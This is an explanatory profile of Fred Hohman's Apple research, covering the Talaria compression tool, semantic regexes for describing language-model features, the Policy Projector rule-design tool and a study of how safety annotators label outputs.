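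The experts didn't think software could fully automate this work, but they wanted help finding the parts of a model that use the most resources. *Talaria* (Hohman, Moritz and colleagues, 2024), which won an honourable mention at CHI, describes a tool for this. The tool translates a model into the operations that the device's hardware will perform, then shows them in a table and a diagram. An engineer can sort the operations by time or memory, pick one that uses a lot of either and simulate compressing it. In the paper's example, one such change cuts running time by 11.55% and the power used for memory by 18.02%. Talaria doesn't predict how the change affects accuracy, so the engineer has to test that separately.

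More than 800 people submitted over 3,600 models to Talaria within two years of its release inside Apple. Hohman and colleagues asked 26 users to rate 20 of its features and interviewed the seven most active. The usage figures are the best evidence that any of Hohman's Apple tools met a need, because people chose to use Talaria in their own work. But the figures don't show how much faster or smaller the models became, and the users interviewed were likely to be among the most satisfied because they were the most active.

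### What studies inside one company can show

All the participants in these studies worked at Apple. This gave Hohman access to things university researchers rarely get: data from real products, 30 specialists in a field that has few, and two years of records from a tool in daily use. Studies like these are good for finding problems that published research overlooks, such as the jittering boxes.

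These studies are weaker evidence of how common those problems are elsewhere. Apple designs its own chips and favours running models on devices, so its engineers may have different priorities from those at a company that runs everything on servers. In *Model Compression in Practice*, Hohman and colleagues warn readers not to treat the experts' advice as universal. They note that their sample leaned towards work on images and video, and that they couldn't watch the experts at work because much of it was sensitive. Participants may also judge a colleague's tool more kindly. Outsiders can't check the confidential data, but they can try Neo and Embedding Atlas, since Apple has published the code for both.

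### Articles about Apple's research

Hohman also kept up his interest in explaining machine learning to a wider audience. He lists 28 articles published on Apple's machine learning research site from 2021 to 2025 among the interactive articles in his curriculum vitae, though he doesn't specify his part in each. Their subjects include recognizing people in photos, improving speech recognition for people who stutter, and the language models behind Apple's AI features. In 2023 he, Samantha Robertson and Halden Lin also published a visual explanation of how menstrual cycles vary, using data from the Apple Women's Health Study.

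## What has he contributed to understanding and guiding language models?

In his work on language models, Hohman returned to the problem of finding out what the units inside a trained network respond to, which he had worked on with Summit. His main contribution is semantic regexes, a compact notation for describing those responses. Angie Boggust led the work while she was at Apple, and Hohman was the last author. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the notation in *Semantic Regexes*, which they presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Hohman also co-wrote two papers about how developers decide which outputs of a language model are acceptable.

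### Features and their descriptions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. Concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge correspond to directions in the space of these lists, and researchers call the directions features. To find them, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, the type of small network that Amplio uses to split up sentence embeddings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out the calculation in *DECODE*. If x is the list of numbers from one layer, the autoencoder computes

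f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry is one feature's activation. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of f at zero, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active at once. This encourages each feature to represent a single concept.

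The features come without names. A researcher can work out what one means by reading the text that activates it. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", for example, probably has to do with mathematics. But a sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to interpret by hand. Automated interpretability uses language models instead. One model, the explainer, writes a description of a feature based on examples of text that activates it. Another, the evaluator, scores how well the description predicts what activates the feature.

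Explainers usually describe features in ordinary prose, which can be vague. In Boggust and colleagues' example, a feature activates on forms of the verb "cover" when they refer to reporting the news. The prose description begins "Verbs related to journalism that denote the act of covering or reporting events", which could lead someone to expect "report" to activate the feature too.

Prose descriptions are also inconsistent. Two features in different layers of one model both activate on the token "Advertisement", but the explainer described one as "the word Advertisement" and the other as "advertisement markers". This is a problem for researchers who trace how a model produces an answer, because they need to recognize features with the same function. According to Boggust and colleagues, even Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* required skilled people to relabel features by hand.

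### A small language for features

Semantic regexes are based on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, but they can match meanings as well as characters. The team developed the semantic regex language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues them. They added a component when it captured a recurring pattern and kept the language readable, and stopped adding components once they could describe every feature they had examined.

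The language has three basic components:

- A symbol matches exact text, so `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Users can restrict any of these to a context. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". Components must appear in the order they are written, and a vertical bar separates alternatives, so `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches both "black and white" and "green or yellow". A question mark makes a component optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy". The journalism feature becomes `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`.

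One feature in the language model GPT-2-Small activates on times followed by "p.m." To describe the feature, the explainer receives the ten passages that activate it most strongly, with the activating words marked, and a short definition of the semantic regex language with some examples. It writes a brief explanation and then the semantic regex, here `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The field allows any time of day, and the symbol requires the characters "p.m." directly after it. "Doors open at 7:30 p.m." would fit the pattern, but "doors open at half past seven in the evening" would not, although it means the same thing.

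### Are the descriptions as accurate as prose?

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two existing methods of generating prose descriptions, max-acts and token-act-pair. Max-acts gives the explainer 20 marked passages and tends to produce long descriptions. Token-act-pair gives it five passages as lists of tokens with their activations, and produces shorter descriptions. The comparison covered 100 features per layer from each of three sets, one from GPT-2-Small and two from Google's Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions.

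They used six measures. For clarity, the evaluator writes new text to fit the description, and the researchers check whether it activates the feature more than random text does. For detection, responsiveness and purity, the evaluator judges which real passages fit the description, and each measure scores those judgements differently. Fuzzing asks whether the description fits the particular words that activate the feature. For faithfulness, the researchers strengthen the feature or switch it off while the model continues a random text, then test whether the description fits the difference. These were the average scores for GPT-2-Small:

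| Measure | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes perform on a par with prose. They tested for non-inferiority, which here means scoring no more than 5% below prose, and found it in five of 18 comparisons: clarity on all three sets of features, detection on GPT-2-Small, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. Max-acts, the longer form of prose, had the higher average in 17 of the 18, with the widest gaps in purity and faithfulness. Semantic regexes beat token-act-pair, the shorter form, on several measures, including clarity on all three sets. "On a par" is therefore a little generous, because semantic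 regexes were about as accurate as the shorter prose and somewhat less accurate than the longer.

The set-up may explain some of the gap. The max-acts explainer was given twice as many passages, and GPT-4o-mini had only a brief definition of the new language to work from, which it sometimes misinterpreted. The team repeated most of the tests on 520 GPT-2 features with the more capable GPT-4o, and concluded that the choice of model didn't change the methods' relative performance. But token-act-pair, which had trailed semantic regexes on four of five measures in the earlier tests, led them on four of five with GPT-4o, though two of those leads were only 0.01. Better explainer models may improve prose descriptions more than they improve semantic regexes.

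The scores are also uncertain. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined four common measures on two other language models. They varied the source of the text, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. Detection was the most stable measure, fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and purity depended heavily on the sample of passages. Individual features' scores changed a lot even when the averages stayed fairly steady. Boggust and colleagues' averages, which cover more than a thousand features per set, are therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one description.

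### Shorter, more consistent, easier to count

The notation has clearer advantages in length and consistency. The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five features per layer of GPT-2-Small and generated five descriptions of each from different random samples of activating text. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, token-act-pair descriptions 12.2% and max-acts descriptions 0.0%. Some of this difference arises because short descriptions in a restricted vocabulary have fewer ways to vary. The consistency is still useful because software can easily spot identical descriptions, though a search for exact matches would miss many duplicates.

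The structure also lets researchers compare whole layers of a model. The team generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features per layer and counted their components. Descriptions of features in later layers had more components, with fewer lexemes and more fields. A simple feature might need only `[:lexeme run:]`, while a more complex one might need `[:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:]`. Earlier research had also found that later layers represent more complex things, but it relied on separate tests of the model, while Boggust and colleagues found the trend in the descriptions themselves. Length is an imperfect measure of complexity, though, because a feature that mixes unrelated concepts can also have a long semantic regex.

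### What 24 experts made of it

To see whether the notation helps people, the team recruited 24 AI experts at Apple. Each read three semantic regexes and three max-acts descriptions, all of different features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2-Small and subtracted the feature's activation on the near miss from its highest activation on the other three. A large difference meant the participant understood what would activate the feature and what wouldn't.

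Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes than with prose descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. Everyone who saw the semantic regex for the "p.m." feature included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the prose description took it to mean any time in the evening. Another feature activated on variants of "expected to". Its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one participant wrote a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss that shouldn't activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

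Prose was better when the extra words gave a useful hint. For example, one feature activates on days of the week within full sentences, but many people given `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

Participants learned the notation from a short description and one example, and they asked more questions about the prose than about the notation, which is good evidence that experts can pick it up quickly. The evidence that it helps them understand features better is weaker, because only about six people saw each description. The team also chose features for which both descriptions were accurate. In practice some descriptions will be wrong, and the study didn't test whether experts would notice the errors or rationalize them, as people in the Gamut study tended to do.

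### Limits and later work

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that semantic regexes can be too terse. Their example, `[:field musician:]`, describes a feature that activates on the names of famous musicians, but it wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature too. The language also doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` covers "Fruit", and it allows several valid descriptions of the same feature. Features that mix many concepts produce long, incoherent lists of alternatives. The team tested only small models, namely Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and GPT-2-Small, which dates from 2019.

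Other researchers don't seem to have adopted or criticized semantic regexes by name yet. A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), still describes features in free text. However, Kim and colleagues criticize the general practice of having language models both write and score descriptions, because errors can go unnoticed when people are so little involved. Their visual analytics tool, DECODE, lets researchers compare and judge several descriptions and scores for each feature. Hohman surveyed tools of this kind in 2018.

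Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 features from a larger Gemma model and found failures that automated scoring had missed. All three found that the most common failure was a feature that activated on passages with no coherent pattern. A better notation, such as semantic regexes, can't fix this because there is no pattern to describe, but it might help with a less common failure, in which descriptions miss a pattern in the wording.

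### Policy Projector: rules for a model's outputs

Hohman has also worked on tools for people who decide how a language model should behave. Michelle Lam of Stanford University led one project while at Apple, with Mary Beth Kery and Kenneth Holstein as advisors and Hohman among the co-authors. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) presents Policy Projector, a tool for writing a model's policy, the rules about which outputs are acceptable. Policy designers at Apple told the team that they do this work mostly in documents, slide decks and discussions of bug reports, which makes it hard to see what the rules leave out.

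Nobody can list everything that people might type into a language model. Lam and colleagues therefore compare policy design to mapmaking, which also depends on choosing what to leave out. Policy Projector starts with a collection of cases, each made up of an input to the model and its output. It places similar outputs near each other on a map, much as Embedding Atlas does. The designer then defines regions of the map, called concepts, by giving each a name, a definition and perhaps some examples, and a language model finds the cases that fit. Finally, the designer attaches rules to the concepts. One example stops a model from endorsing medical products:

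IF Medical Advice AND Endorsement

THEN SUPPRESS Endorsement AND ADD Source Attribution

The rule does not affect medical advice that contains no endorsement. Other rules can block an output or put a warning before it. Policy Projector suppresses or adds a concept by training a small adjustment to the model's internal representations on a handful of examples. Training takes about 24 seconds, so designers can quickly see what a rule does.

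Twelve Apple employees who work on AI safety policy tried Policy Projector in one-hour sessions. They designed rules for an imaginary feature that summarizes emails and text messages, using 400 messages written by red teamers. When they first looked for gaps in a familiar list of harms, four found none, but all 12 then found gaps with the tool. Together they wrote 24 policies, including one that warns about violent threats instead of blocking them, because the person receiving a threat needs to know about it. Eleven said the tool helped them write policies.

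All the participants used the tool after already spending time thinking about gaps, and the study had no comparison group, so the tool may not account for all of the benefits. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't support reliable quantitative conclusions about outcomes.

The team's technical tests had mixed results. For ten of the participants' concepts, the software found 99.2% of the matching cases, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged were correct. Suppressing an unwanted concept reduced the share of summaries containing it from 72% to 31%. These results are good enough for trying out a rule but not for relying on it in a product, and the team doesn't consider the method ready for that use.

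### What annotators mean by "unsafe"

Developers also need people or models to apply a policy by labelling outputs as safe or unsafe, and they use these labels in training and testing. The annotators often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from a project that Hohman and Leon Gatys co-advised, examines why. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. Developers should respond differently to each cause, but they can't tell from a majority vote which one they are dealing with.

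Asking annotators to explain themselves is expensive, and their answers may not reflect how they decided. The team instead trained a simple model of each annotator from the labels alone. A language model first compiled 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and software marked which ones appeared in each text. The simple model then learned which concepts led the annotator to choose "unsafe". One version learns rules such as "unsafe if A and B appear together, or if C appears". Another gives each concept a weight that can't be negative, so no concept can make a text count as safer.

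The team had considered sparse autoencoders, but these are meant to capture every concept a language model represents, and the team needed only those relevant to safety.

Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the model's reply. Clearer instructions could prevent this mistake. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy hadn't clearly addressed.

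The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80% for these annotator models, but when the team modelled five language models acting as annotators, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across two datasets. For one annotator, the rules identified only 47% of the outputs it had labelled unsafe. The method can show where to look for a misunderstanding, but it only partly explains how an annotator decides.

### Safety as a reason for the work

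All three papers give safety as a reason for the research. Boggust and colleagues write that understanding a model's features helps people "assess its alignment, and intervene to ensure safe outcomes". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues mention detecting deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also suggest that similar structured languages could define safety guardrails, though they haven't tested semantic regexes for either purpose.

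Lam and colleagues worry about failures that developers didn't anticipate, such as racist assessments of résumés, and about the habit of fixing them one bug report at a time. Policy maps are meant to help developers check that they have the right policy, whereas other methods train a model to follow one. Oesterling and colleagues focus on harmful text and argue that majority votes can erase minority views about what counts as harm.

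Hohman linked interpretability to AI safety in his NASA fellowship proposal, but he doesn't appear to have made any other public statement of his own about AI risk or governance.
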